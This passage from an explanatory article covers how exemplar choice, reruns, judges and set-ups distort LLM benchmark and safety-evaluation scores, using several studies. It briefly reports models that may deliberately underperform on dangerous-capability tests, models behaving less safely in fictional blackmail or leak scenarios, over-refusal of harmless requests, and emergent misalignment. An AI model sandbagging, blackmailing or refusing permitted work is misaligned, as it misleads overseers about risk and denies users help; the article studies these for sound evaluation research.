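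Reruns are still needed at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each combination of model, reasoning strategy and task 30 times in *ReasonBENCH*. The scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7. On one question-answering task, the best strategy outscored the second-best strategy in only 77% of pairs of runs.

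In their breakdown of individual results, shifts that affected a whole run accounted for only about 1% of the variance. About a quarter remained unexplained after they allowed for how well each system did on each item. Since only the execution changed between reruns, most of this quarter is probably noise in single answers, which averages out over a long test.

Noise in single answers matters more when the evaluator wants a verdict on each prompt. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B responded to each harmful request 20 times with different random seeds and temperatures. A single response agreed 92.5% of the time with the majority verdict on whether the model refused.

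A rerun can also return a stored response instead of a new one. The service Anand used to query the judges at first returned exact copies of earlier responses for 99.8% of the repeated requests, which would have made the judges seem perfectly consistent. An evaluator who sees no noise should check for stored responses before concluding that there is none.

### Small average effects, large interactions

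Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, broke down the error in two benchmarks, AILuminate and MMLU. AILuminate is a safety test in which three AI judges assessed 141 replies from four models. MMLU needs no judge because it has an answer key.

| Source, AILuminate | Share | Source, MMLU | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% | Items | 79.9% |
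| Items within a hazard category | 20.8% | Item × model | 10.5% |
| Item × judge | 16.7% | Model | 6.7% |
| Prompt × judge | 12.4% | All prompt terms | 2.7% |
| Prompt wording | under 0.5% | | |

On AILuminate, the wording of the prompt had almost no effect on average, but its effect differed between judges. Someone who looked only at the average score for each wording would have missed this.

The share for prompts on MMLU is small partly because the percentages describe the error of an average over 200 questions and four wordings, which reduces the prompt terms. With a single wording, these terms would be about four times as large, or roughly 10% of the total. Their share would also grow on a longer test, because adding questions reduces the item terms but not the average effect of a wording.

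Messing also found that intervals fail in the way the worked example predicts. In a simulation based on human votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' replies, AI judges replaced the voters. A nominal 95% interval based on one judge and one prompt performed reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 it contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time.

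None of these studies estimated a variance component for exemplar sets, and the shares differ too much between benchmarks to borrow safely. Messing recommends a small pilot in which every condition occurs with every other. For exemplars, 50 items under ten sets with two runs each would take 1,000 calls per model. Estimates from a pilot can be rough, and a component can come out negative. A negative estimate means that the design can't separate that source from noise, not that the source has no effect (*How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, 2026).

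### Estimating a hundred scores from a few hundred answers

A standard error describes the average over exemplar sets. An evaluator may also want to know how the scores are distributed, for example how low they fall under the worst 5% of sets. Running 100 sets on 300 items would take 30,000 calls. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced PromptEval, which estimates the distribution from a small share of those calls. They varied prompt templates, but the method works for any given pool of prompts, so an evaluator could vary exemplar sets instead.

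The method first spreads the calls evenly, so with 600 calls, each of the 100 sets would get six items and each item would appear with two sets. Six answers alone provide very little information about a set, and the set may have drawn easy items. PromptEval therefore fits an item response model with equal discriminations to all 600 answers at once, separately for each AI model under test. The trait value θ here describes how well the AI model does with a particular set. The fitted values are used to predict each set's 294 missing answers. The set's estimated score is the average of its six observed results and 294 predictions, and the 100 estimated scores form the distribution. Polo and colleagues improved the estimates by using features of the prompts, so that results from one prompt help estimate scores for similar prompts.

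On MMLU, the number of answers needed to run two templates in full was enough to estimate the distribution of scores over 100 templates accurately. The middle of the distribution needed the fewest answers, and the extremes, including the worst case, needed more. When 15 models were run under all 100 templates, scores averaged over the whole benchmark varied relatively little, and Llama 3 70B Instruct always came first. Within single subjects, the best and worst templates were typically about 10 points apart for most models.

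PromptEval assumes that a set shifts all items by the same amount in log-odds. It has no item × set term, so it leaves out the differences that a DIF analysis is meant to detect. If a set makes a model favour the answer "negative", the method will predict too few right answers on negative reviews and too many on positive ones. The estimated total may still be accurate if the sampled items are a balanced mix. PrismEval allows shifts in single items, but it has to estimate more parameters from the same answers.

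Unlike PromptEval, the software package *N²* (2025) uses results from similar models and tasks. In tests on the PromptEval data, it could estimate the score distributions for missing combinations of model and task, even when 30% were missing.

*RELIABLEEVAL* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method that also works for scores other than right or wrong. It draws complete prompts at random from all those that preserve the meaning, including prompts with different exemplars, and calculates how many draws are enough. It suggests aiming for an error of at most 1 point with 90% probability, for both the mean and the variance. If scores on a long test have a standard deviation of 3 points across exemplar sets, estimating the mean alone to this standard takes (1.645 × 3)², or about 25 sets.

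The number of exemplar sets needed depends heavily on the model. For five leading models of the time, the standard deviation of MMLU scores across prompts ranged from under 1 point to almost 6. To save money, Lior and colleagues suggest finding the number with a cheap model first. Llama 3.1 8B needed at least as many prompts as Llama 3.3 70B, so it gave a safe estimate for the larger model. Their procedure compares smaller samples with a reference sample of 100 prompts. Estimates close to 100 are too low, because a sample that contains nearly all the reference prompts will produce nearly the same results.

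### Which sets could the evaluator have drawn?

Dividing the exemplar variance by the number of sets is correct only if the evaluator drew the sets independently from a defined population. The definition must specify where the exemplars come from, how many each set contains, and the rules for their order, labels and format. An example is "five questions drawn at random from the subject's development questions, in random order".

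The choice of population matters as much as the number of draws. Admitting three more judges lowered the limit for MT-Bench in Anand's study from 0.798 to 0.60. Exemplar sets with balanced labels will probably vary less than unrestricted sets and so need fewer draws, but the result then applies only to balanced sets. A single unsuitable member can account for most of the error. Messing excluded a fifth MMLU prompt that didn't tell the model to answer with a letter and so produced many cut-off replies. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt terms from 2.7% of the error to 70%.

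Hand-picked exemplar sets often resemble each other. Ten sets by the same author may share a style, a level of difficulty or some questions. If their effects on a model's score correlate at 0.5, averaging over all ten is only about as precise as averaging over two independent sets. MMLU reserves five exemplars per subject, and trying many orders of those five doesn't show how the model would do with other exemplars.

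Choosing sets by their results is worse, because the error no longer averages out to zero. If a developer tries ten sets whose scores have a standard deviation of 3 points and reports the best score, it will overstate typical performance by about 4.6 points on average. Messing calculated the same kind of gain for a developer who submits 27 versions of a model to Chatbot Arena and publishes only the best. With one AI judge and one prompt, the expected gain was 56 points on the Arena's Elo scale. Averaging over three judges and five prompts reduced it to 32.

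A default prompt can skew a comparison between models even if nobody chose it for its score. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) compared the published scores of embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, with the same models' scores under many other prompts. Some published scores were near the top of the model's range and others near the bottom, so the defaults favoured some models over others.

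The exemplar set that scores highest in a small trial may not be the best one. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that the top-ranked prompt frequently changes when the evaluation is repeated under slightly different conditions. Ranking prompts by the lower confidence bounds of their scores, instead of the scores themselves, made the choice more stable where scores varied a lot.

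An evaluator may choose exemplars by hand for good reasons, such as quality or coverage of the subject. Generalizability theory then treats the sets as fixed, as Messing does with deliberately selected judge models. The standard error no longer includes the exemplar terms, and the score describes performance with those sets only. To extend the claim to other sets, the evaluator would have to write down the selection rules, have other people build new sets from them, and measure how much the scores change.

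## Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines an impressive skill as dangerous only if it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm. Developers usually run these tests before releasing a model and use the results to help decide which safeguards it needs.

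Large developers publish the rules for that decision in their safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve of these in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They expect a framework to contain if-then rules that require safeguards to reach a matching standard if a measure of risk reaches its threshold. Whether a model triggers such a rule depends on its score, not its rank among other models. The frameworks also have some legal force. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice must supply one to the EU AI Office, and California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework.

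Few frameworks tie the rule to a precise number. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they accept, and their thresholds often used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The evaluator then has to decide which test score corresponds to the threshold. One option is the score that human experts get on the same test.

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes three common types of assessment. Exemplars matter differently in each.

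| Assessment | Comparison | Role of the exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Relative | A new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe enough | Both models should get the same ones |
| Bottleneck | A model with a fixed reference, such as expert performance on a skill that attackers usually lack | The score itself must not depend on which ones the evaluator picked |
| Threat simulation | People who have the model with people who don't, on a large part of a simulated project | The participants write their own prompts |

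A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model's capability crosses a threshold, so it needs both stable traits and items that are equally hard under every admissible exemplar set.

### Best score or average score

For bottleneck assessments, the Frontier Model Forum recommends finding out what various people could get a model to do under well-prepared conditions, as well as what it does by default. Exemplars are then part of elicitation, along with better instructions, better tools and versions of the model that rarely refuse. People who want to misuse a model choose their own prompts, and a claim that the model lacks a skill is false if any available prompt elicits it. On this view, the highest score across exemplar sets is the one that matters, so a wide spread of scores is not a defect in the test.

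An evaluator uses an answer key to identify the best exemplar set, but most users don't have one. Someone who needs help with an unsolved problem can't grade the answers from ten exemplar sets and keep the best, so their results will be closer to the average over sets. The average is also fairer when the threshold comes from human experts. If the experts answered each question once, comparing their typical score with a model's best score from ten sets favours the model.

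The need to compare models is another reason to test under ordinary conditions. The highest score found for a model depends on how many exemplars its evaluators tried, so a new model can overtake an old one merely because its evaluators tried more. For relative assessments, the Frontier Model Forum's list of good practices includes applying few-shot prompting consistently across models and repeating the runs with varied prompts.

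The relevant score therefore depends on the user. Someone with a stock of solved problems can test sets of exemplars on them and use the best set on new problems, while someone without solved problems can expect roughly the average score. The Frontier Model Forum advises matching the elicitation effort to what realistic adversaries could invest. It also suggests leaving a buffer, because people keep finding better techniques after a model's release.

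### The luck in a best of ten

Even when the best score is the right target, the highest observed score tends to overstate it. Suppose a model's scores across admissible exemplar sets are roughly normal, with a mean of 46% and a standard deviation of 3 points, and the threshold is 50%. A single random set puts the model over the threshold 9% of the time. The highest of ten scores is expected to lie 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

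46 + 1.54 × 3 ≈ 50.6

The model has a 62% chance of crossing the threshold with at least one of the ten exemplar sets. Two evaluators who each draw their own ten sets and report the highest score would therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model 47% of the time.

Part of the 4.6-point gain may be real, because some exemplar sets may help the model on any question of this kind. The rest is luck: a set happened to suit these particular questions, or the model had a good run. If ρ is the share of the variance between sets that comes from lasting differences, the winning set's expected score on new questions is

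46 + ρ × 4.6

| Share of variance from lasting differences (ρ) | Expected best score on the original questions | Same set's expected score on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.6% | 46.0% |
| 0.28 | 50.6% | 47.3% |
| 0.5 | 50.6% | 48.3% |
| 1 | 50.6% | 50.6% |

The illustrative variances used for generalizability theory would give the value of 0.28 on a test of 200 questions. Even if no set were better than any other, the item × set and residual components (0.01 and 0.12) alone would spread the scores by about 2.5 points. Li and colleagues saw something similar on GSM8K, where much of the best order's apparent advantage did not carry over to new questions.

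An evaluator can remove this bias by choosing the exemplar set on one group of items and scoring the model on held-out items. If that score is still clearly above the threshold, luck in the search can't explain it.

A held-out score below the threshold is harder to interpret. With 200 held-out items, a score of 47.3% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the one-sided 95% upper limit for similar questions is about 53%. Showing that a model with that score is below the 50% threshold would take more than 900 items. Stelling and colleagues want thresholds to include a safety margin, but their reason is that dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly, rather than sampling error.

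An inflated maximum is acceptable for deciding which models need further assessment. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may prefer to send too many models for further assessment, since missing a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test. The maximum is less suitable as a final verdict because it depends on how many exemplar sets the developer tries. For the same model, the expected best score is 48.5% with three sets and 53.5% with 100, so a developer who wanted to avoid the safeguards could try fewer sets. A model might also underperform deliberately, which no choice of exemplars can rule out.

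### Two protocols from 2026

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a 32-billion-parameter model that writes and reasons about code. Meta gave it knowledge tests and agent tasks and compared it with three other open models. It generally performed no better than the others, so Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to increase risk. When Code World Model or Llama 4 Maverick answered a multiple-choice question in the wrong format, another language model extracted the answer before scoring.

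Meta also tried different system prompts, the standing instructions that come before the user's message. This is close to an invariance test, but it varied the instructions rather than the exemplars. The table shows Code World Model's accuracy on four multiple-choice tests, with Meta's figures for human experts where the report lists them alongside the scores.

| Test | Experts | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Prompt 6 |
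|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 28.9% | 32.3% | 31.3% | 28.8% | 31.9% | 29.5% |
| Virology | 22% | 21.8% | 24.0% | 24.0% | 21.2% | 22.3% | 20.2% |
| Human pathogens | 31% | 29.4% | 31.4% | 34.0% | 30.9% | 31.3% | 28.9% |
| Laboratory protocols | – | 49.5% | 53.1% | 52.5% | 48.6% | 52.6% | 49.8% |

In both virology and human pathogens, the model scored above the expert figure with three prompts and below it with the other three, though Meta describes the differences between prompts as small. Run-to-run noise may explain part of the spread, but probably not all of it, because prompts 2, 3 and 5 took the top three places on every test, which would happen by chance only about once in 8,000 times. Under prompt 2 the model had no system prompt, and prompt 3 was a single sentence asking it to work step by step.

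For all of its text-only chemistry and biology tests, Meta used no system prompt, instead of picking the best-scoring prompt setting for each test. Its main result for human pathogens is therefore 31.2%, almost the same as the experts' figure, rather than 34.0%. Choosing one setting for several tests leaves less room for luck than choosing one for each, but some remains because Meta apparently chose the setting on the same tests that it then reported.

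The 95% interval for the 31.2% is ±7.8 points. Meta calculated it by resampling the questions and the repeated runs, but not the prompts. With 100 questions, leaving out the prompts makes little difference. On a biology test with 1,273 questions, the interval is ±2.3 points. If scores on that test varied across prompts with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which would fit the table, including the prompts would widen the interval to about ±3.7 points.

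The six-prompt comparison covered only Code World Model. If the other models had less tuning of this kind, their scores may be too low by comparison. That would strengthen Meta's conclusion, because Code World Model did no better than the others even with more tuning.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler protocol for a much larger open model, with 501 billion parameters. Beam and 12 other models answered each knowledge question in a single turn, without tools or exemplars, so there were no exemplars to choose. Reflection AI ran every test three times and averaged over all the attempts. Testing without exemplars may miss ability that they would have brought out, although strong models often do as well without them.

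On three of the tests, the prompt told models to answer using a template whose placeholder started with a dollar sign. Some models copied the dollar sign, and the scoring program then treated clear answers as missing. Reflection AI removed the sign from all models' answers before scoring. A worked exemplar might have prevented the problem, so the scoring fix partly substituted for one.

The results also show when exemplar effects can be ignored. On a 2026 version of the human pathogens test, all 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%, against an expert reference of 31%. A shift of a few points would leave every model far above the expert reference. Rankings are usually more stable than threshold verdicts when conditions change, but here the ranking is much less secure. The top five models, led by Beam, were within one point of each other, which is only three of each model's 300 answers.

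### What takes the place of exemplars in agent tasks

In an agent task, a model works through many steps, such as running commands and reading the results, instead of answering one question. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) divides such a task into instructions, tools, the agent's submission and an automatic check. There may be no worked examples, but other parts of the test serve a similar purpose. The instructions specify the task and the format. The tools determine what the agent can try, and the software around the model determines how much of its earlier work remains available to it.

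The closest equivalent of an exemplar is a sample transcript, a record of how an agent solved another task. As with an exemplar, an agent may copy an irrelevant detail, such as the order of the commands, or follow a method that doesn't fit the new task. Meta's instructions for cybersecurity tasks included a minimal transcript, a sample command in the required format.

Help during a task can also act like a worked example. In one of Meta's tests, an agent that failed an intermediate step received the output of a successful attempt at that step and could continue to the next. The four models completed 41% to 54% of the steps on average, but none completed any of the ten challenges. The percentage of steps therefore measures what a model can do when given part of the solution. However, Meta gave its cybersecurity agents only two basic tools and acknowledges that richer ones might have revealed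 more ability.

Agent tests often give a model several attempts, so evaluators must again choose between the best score and the average. Meta counted a cybersecurity challenge as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeded, because a real attacker can try repeatedly. This rule is reasonable when the attacker can see which attempt worked. It would make no sense for a four-option multiple-choice test, where a model guessing at random would be right at least once in ten attempts on 94% of the questions.

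If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

If clearer instructions raise a model's chance of solving a task in one attempt from 5% to 10%, its chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts rises from 40% to 65%. If they raise the single-attempt chance from 50% to 60%, the ten-attempt chance stays above 99.9%. Counting the best of ten attempts can therefore greatly exaggerate the effect of the instructions on a single attempt, or hide it completely.

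Scoring models on their best attempt instead of their average can change how they rank. On one agent test with ten tasks, Beam's average score was 27.9%, which placed it eleventh of 13 models. Counting only the best of its three attempts at each task, it scored 51.6% and came fifth. Of two models with the same average, the less consistent one will have the higher best score. Three AI judges graded the attempts, so some of the gain may come from lenient verdicts. A user without such judges would have to recognise the good attempt themselves.

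With so few tasks, the effect of a change in the set-up is hard to detect, because McNemar's test requires at least six changed results. Liu and colleagues include up to ten versions of each task, with different prompts or small changes in the details, and run each model ten times. To show how much the wording matters, an evaluator would have to change it separately from the details of the task.

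### ARC-AGI-3 under two set-ups

The results of ARC-AGI-3, which is not a dangerous-capability evaluation, show how much the set-up can affect agents' scores. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the model has to work out by playing. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 100% with one set-up and 70.3% with another. The table also includes results for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, from the same article, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

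| Model | Standard set-up | Provider's set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard set-up gives every model the same minimal interface, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other set-up uses the model provider's own memory features. For GPT-6 Astra, these features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

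OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* defends testing models with their reasoning kept and long conversations summarised. These two settings tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI argues that its models learn to work this way in training and that its products use the same settings.

The games and the criterion for success are the same in both set-ups, so by that standard the change is admissible. But the provider's set-up gives the model a better memory, so the gain is better understood as a real improvement in the model together with its software than as measurement error. ARC Prize reports the two results separately because the standard set-up compares models under equal conditions, while the provider's set-up shows what a model can do with the features built for it.

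For a capability threshold, the provider's set-up is usually more relevant, because people who use the product get those features. If a framework set its threshold at 80%, GPT-6.2 Astra would trigger the safeguards under the provider's set-up but not the standard one. An evaluator who used only the standard set-up would have underestimated what users can obtain.

The set-up also changed how much reasoning effort mattered. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort, from none to maximum. The model's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard set-up, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% in the provider's. Someone who varied the effort only in the provider's set-up would have concluded that it hardly matters.

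The 99.9% is the best of six results, and maximum effort gave 98.6%, so luck may account for a little of it. But choosing the best result can't explain the gap between the set-ups, because the lowest score with the provider's features is 34 points above the highest score without them.

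## Alignment evaluations

In a capability evaluation, a high score under one exemplar set shows that the model can do the task, even if other sets give lower scores. An alignment evaluation has no best performance to elicit. If one exemplar set makes a model truthful on every question, the evaluator learns that the model can be truthful, but not how truthful it is when nobody steers it.

The exemplars can also change the tendency the test is meant to measure. In a test of whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, no exemplar is neutral, because each has to contain either an answer or a refusal. A competent reader who sees three refusals could reasonably infer that refusing is the policy, so asking what such a reader would do doesn't solve the problem.

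Leaving out the exemplars removes their effect on the score, but a zero-shot score still describes behaviour in one particular context, and people often use models with a lot of other text in the context. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that models' stated beliefs and behaviour change as context accumulates. It had models research political and historical figures, half conservative-leaning and half progressive-leaning, and measured the models' political positions with 51 survey questions. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that a model's setting should affect its values even if nobody tells it to play a role. It cites a test by Anthropic in which a model's preferences shifted substantially depending on who asked and how, although that test covered one model family and a narrow scenario.

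### Three models in 48 configurations

*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) measured how often the evaluator's choices change which of two models looks better aligned. It varied four settings and tested Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi-1.5 9B on five benchmarks. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social bias, ToxiGen covers implicit hate speech, and XSTest checks for refusals of harmless requests.

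| Setting | Versions |
|---|---|
| Prompt template | 4 |
| Choice of the next token | 3 (the most probable one, or sampling at temperature 0.3 or 0.7) |
| Number of exemplars | 3 (none, three or five) |
| Scoring | 2 (an extraction rule for written answers, or option probabilities) |

Four of the five benchmarks have 36 configurations with written answers and 12 with option probabilities, fewer because probability scoring needs no sampling. CrowS-Pairs allows only probability scoring, so it has 12 configurations. Across three models, this gives 612 results.

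For two models on one benchmark, let N₊ be the number of configurations in which the first model scores higher, N₋ the number in which the second does, and |C| the total number of configurations. Then

Rank-flip rate = min(N₊, N₋) / |C|

The rate is 0 if the two models never swap places and 0.5 if each is ahead in half the configurations. The table gives the highest rate among the three pairs of models and how many of the six possible orderings of the models occurred.

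| Benchmark | All configurations | Written answers only | Option probabilities only | Orderings, all configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.479 | 0.361 | 0 | 5 |
| BBQ | 0.438 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 0.354 | 0.361 | 0.417 | 5 |
| XSTest | 0.292 | 0.361 | 0.167 | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.250 | – | 0.250 | 3 |

The 0.479 on TruthfulQA means one model was ahead in 23 of the 48 configurations and the other in up to 25. Two evaluators who picked different configurations at random would disagree about half the time on which model is more truthful.

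Much of this disagreement comes from the scoring method. With option probabilities, no two models swapped places on TruthfulQA. With written answers, the model that was usually behind led in at most 13 of the 36 configurations. The total of 23 is therefore possible only if different models led under the two scoring methods, one in at least 23 of the 36 configurations with written answers and the other in at least 10 of the 12 with probabilities. The split is even clearer on BBQ, where one model led in all 12 probability configurations but in only nine of the 36 with written answers. On ToxiGen and XSTest, the reversal rate is no lower for written answers alone, so mixing scoring methods can't explain those reversals.

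On XSTest, an evaluator could have reported the three models in any of the six possible orders without using an unusual setting. Without sampling at temperature 0.7, only five of these orders occur. An order counts even if it occurs in only one of the 48 configurations, and a lead of a single answer in 295 is enough. The rank-flip rate is more informative. In each pair, the model that was usually behind led in at most 14 configurations, so the models have a usual order, with many exceptions.

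These results are weak evidence about exemplars specifically, because Li, Fan and Zhuang changed the number of exemplars but drew only one set of three and one set of five. If a score differs between the two, the cause could be the number, the particular exemplars or their order. Reversals also happened without any exemplars, in a small zero-shot subset with two templates and both scoring methods, where at least two models swapped places on four of the five benchmarks.

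Interactions, including those between the model and the settings, accounted for 41% to 54% of the variance in the scores for written answers. A setting's average effect would therefore be a poor guide to its effect on a particular model. Even with the same nominal settings, Qwen2.5 7B's score on TruthfulQA differed by up to 21.7 points between three popular evaluation packages, which each score a different kind of answer. Li, Fan and Zhuang therefore also propose a card for recording the settings behind a score.

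### Several traits behind one safety score

Model rankings can also change because a benchmark measures several traits and a change in the prompt affects some of them more than others. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for such traits in eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items and 192 models. They fitted a two-parameter item response model to each benchmark separately, then ran a factor analysis on the trait estimates for the 134 models with complete results.

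Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor explained 47% of the variance between models and fitted poorly. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost uncorrelated (0.01), so evidence that exemplars don't affect a model's refusals is no evidence that they don't affect its truthfulness.

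Refusing more often raises some safety scores and lowers others. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless ones (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). An average over both kinds of benchmark can therefore hide a large effect of changing the exemplars. Suppose adding an exemplar with a refusal makes a model refuse 88% of harmful requests instead of 73%, but answer 73% of harmless ones instead of 88%. The average score is about 81% with or without that exemplar.

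Item discrimination varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark, so a change in strictness would shift the log-odds of some items much more than others. This conflicts with the assumption in PromptEval that a prompt shifts all items equally.

Stewart and colleagues asked whether even HarmBench alone measures one trait, which they call "harmful refusal". They withheld a fifth of the results of 81 AI models on 398 items and tested how well different statistical models predicted the withheld results. Log-loss measures the prediction error, and the last column converts it into the typical probability that the statistical model gave to the actual result.

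| Statistical model | Log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| One trait, two-parameter model | 0.470 | 63% |
| One trait, plus a minimum chance of passing each item | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three traits, by type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven traits, by kind of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

The three types are direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The traits for direct and embedded requests correlated at 0.79, but the copyright trait correlated with them at only 0.45 and 0.60. A plausible reason is that a model can reproduce only text it has memorised, even if it tends to comply with requests. After Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, two traits still predicted better than one, with a log-loss of 0.278 instead of 0.293. They don't treat this small gain as proof of two distinct traits.

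Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a single trait to HarmBench, but their version had 296 items, so it probably left out the 100 copyright requests. That omission could explain why the two studies seem to conflict.

An exemplar that refuses a direct request might make a model stricter about other direct requests without changing how it handles copyrighted text. A differential item functioning (DIF) analysis that matches models on one overall score could then flag many items even though only one trait has changed. Something similar may have happened in the comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic models, where most flags disappeared once Stewart and colleagues matched models within each type of request.

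### Safety scores and capability

A safety score may also reflect a model's general capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined this for agents, using four benchmarks and up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark, R-Judge, the model reads records of agents' actions and decides whether each record is unsafe. The table gives the rank correlation with MMLU for three scores that Wang and colleagues calculated from the same R-Judge answers of 20 models.

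| R-Judge score | What it rewards | Correlation with MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Finding unsafe records without too many false alarms | 0.76 |
| Balanced accuracy | Judging unsafe and safe records correctly, with equal weight | 0.71 |
| Specificity | Recognising safe records | 0.16 |

Whether R-Judge seems to measure capability thus depends on the formula. F1, its headline score, has a further weakness. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives

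F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

Five of 21 models scored below 0.690, although all of them could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. In a few-shot version of the test, majority label bias could make a weak model look better. If most exemplars were labeled "unsafe", the model might give that answer more often and so score closer to 0.690.

AgentHarm, another of the four, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Exemplars that teach an agent to use its tools better could lower its safety score even if its willingness to do harm stays the same. Of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89 out of 1. It also had the worst specificity on R-Judge, where it recognised only 4% of the safe records as safe.

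AgentHarm seems to measure something besides capability. After adjustment for MMLU and GPQA, its scores correlated at 0.72 with a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests under jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safeguards. The interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the result doesn't extend to safety in general. In fictional scenarios that gave models a reason to blackmail someone or leak information, more capable models tended to behave less safely. The correlation between capability and safe behavior was −0.44 among 21 models but only −0.16 in a larger group of 40.

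Results from small groups of models can be very misleading. Among the first seven models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. An exemplar study with three models, like *SafetyRepro*, can show that rankings sometimes reverse, but not how common this is across models.

### Questionnaires

Researchers also measure models' attitudes with questionnaires written for people. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and varied the prompts in three ways.

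Rewording the statements alone would have made the questionnaires look reliable, because most models were about as consistent across the two versions as 150 American participants who answered both. Most models also kept at least 75% of their answers when a question mark replaced the colon at the end of the prompt. Reversing the answer options, so that the scale ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", reduced consistency far more. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the statements about sexism, and Llama 3.1 8B to 28% of those about racism. Random answers on a five-point scale would agree 20% of the time.

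The questionnaires also failed to predict behaviour in use, even though their scores correlated with each other much as theory predicts. Jung and colleagues had the models write reference letters, recommend neighbourhoods to people moving house, and give advice on moral dilemmas. Models with lower scores for sexism and racism tended to show more bias in their letters and recommendations, possibly because blunt statements about women or Black people trigger a model's safety training while a request for a reference letter doesn't. The comparison covered 12 models, so the size of the correlations is uncertain.

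Many of the answers models give to questionnaires may reflect response habits more than attitudes. Didenko and colleagues cite a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 questionnaires, some of which contain statements with opposite meanings. People who agree with a statement tend to disagree with its opposite, with correlations of −0.69 to −0.82. In models, the correlations were +0.61 to +0.81, so models that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite too. Response habits explained 81% to 90% of the variance in the models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% for people. A single exemplar with the answer "agree" might therefore shift a model's answers to a whole questionnaire without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

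### Narrow examples with broad effects

Examples can also change a model's behaviour on subjects that they don't mention. In the best-known case, models fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of computer code with security flaws gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment.

Exemplars in the prompt can sometimes have a similar effect without any training. In earlier work, researchers fine-tuned models on harmless facts about a historical figure, none of which was enough to identify the person. The models could then adopt that person's views on other subjects, including ethics. *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that exemplars alone can produce this kind of change. The effect didn't appear with three other datasets from the earlier work, on German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names.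 An early attempt to produce emergent misalignment with exemplars alone also failed.

Exemplars can distort an alignment evaluation even when each one is correct and unrelated to the topic of the test, because their effect depends on what the set as a whole suggests about who is answering.

### No stable trait, or a stable response to context

Shifts like these have two possible interpretations. The model may have no stable disposition to be truthful or to refuse, only different behaviour in different contexts, in which case an average over contexts describes none of them. Or it may have a stable disposition that responds to context in a regular way, as a calm person may still get angry when provoked.

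The difference can be written as a formula. Let zₛ be a feature of exemplar set s that the evaluator can count, such as the number of refusals in it. For model m and item i,

log-odds of refusing = θₘ + κₘzₛ + eₘₛ − βᵢ

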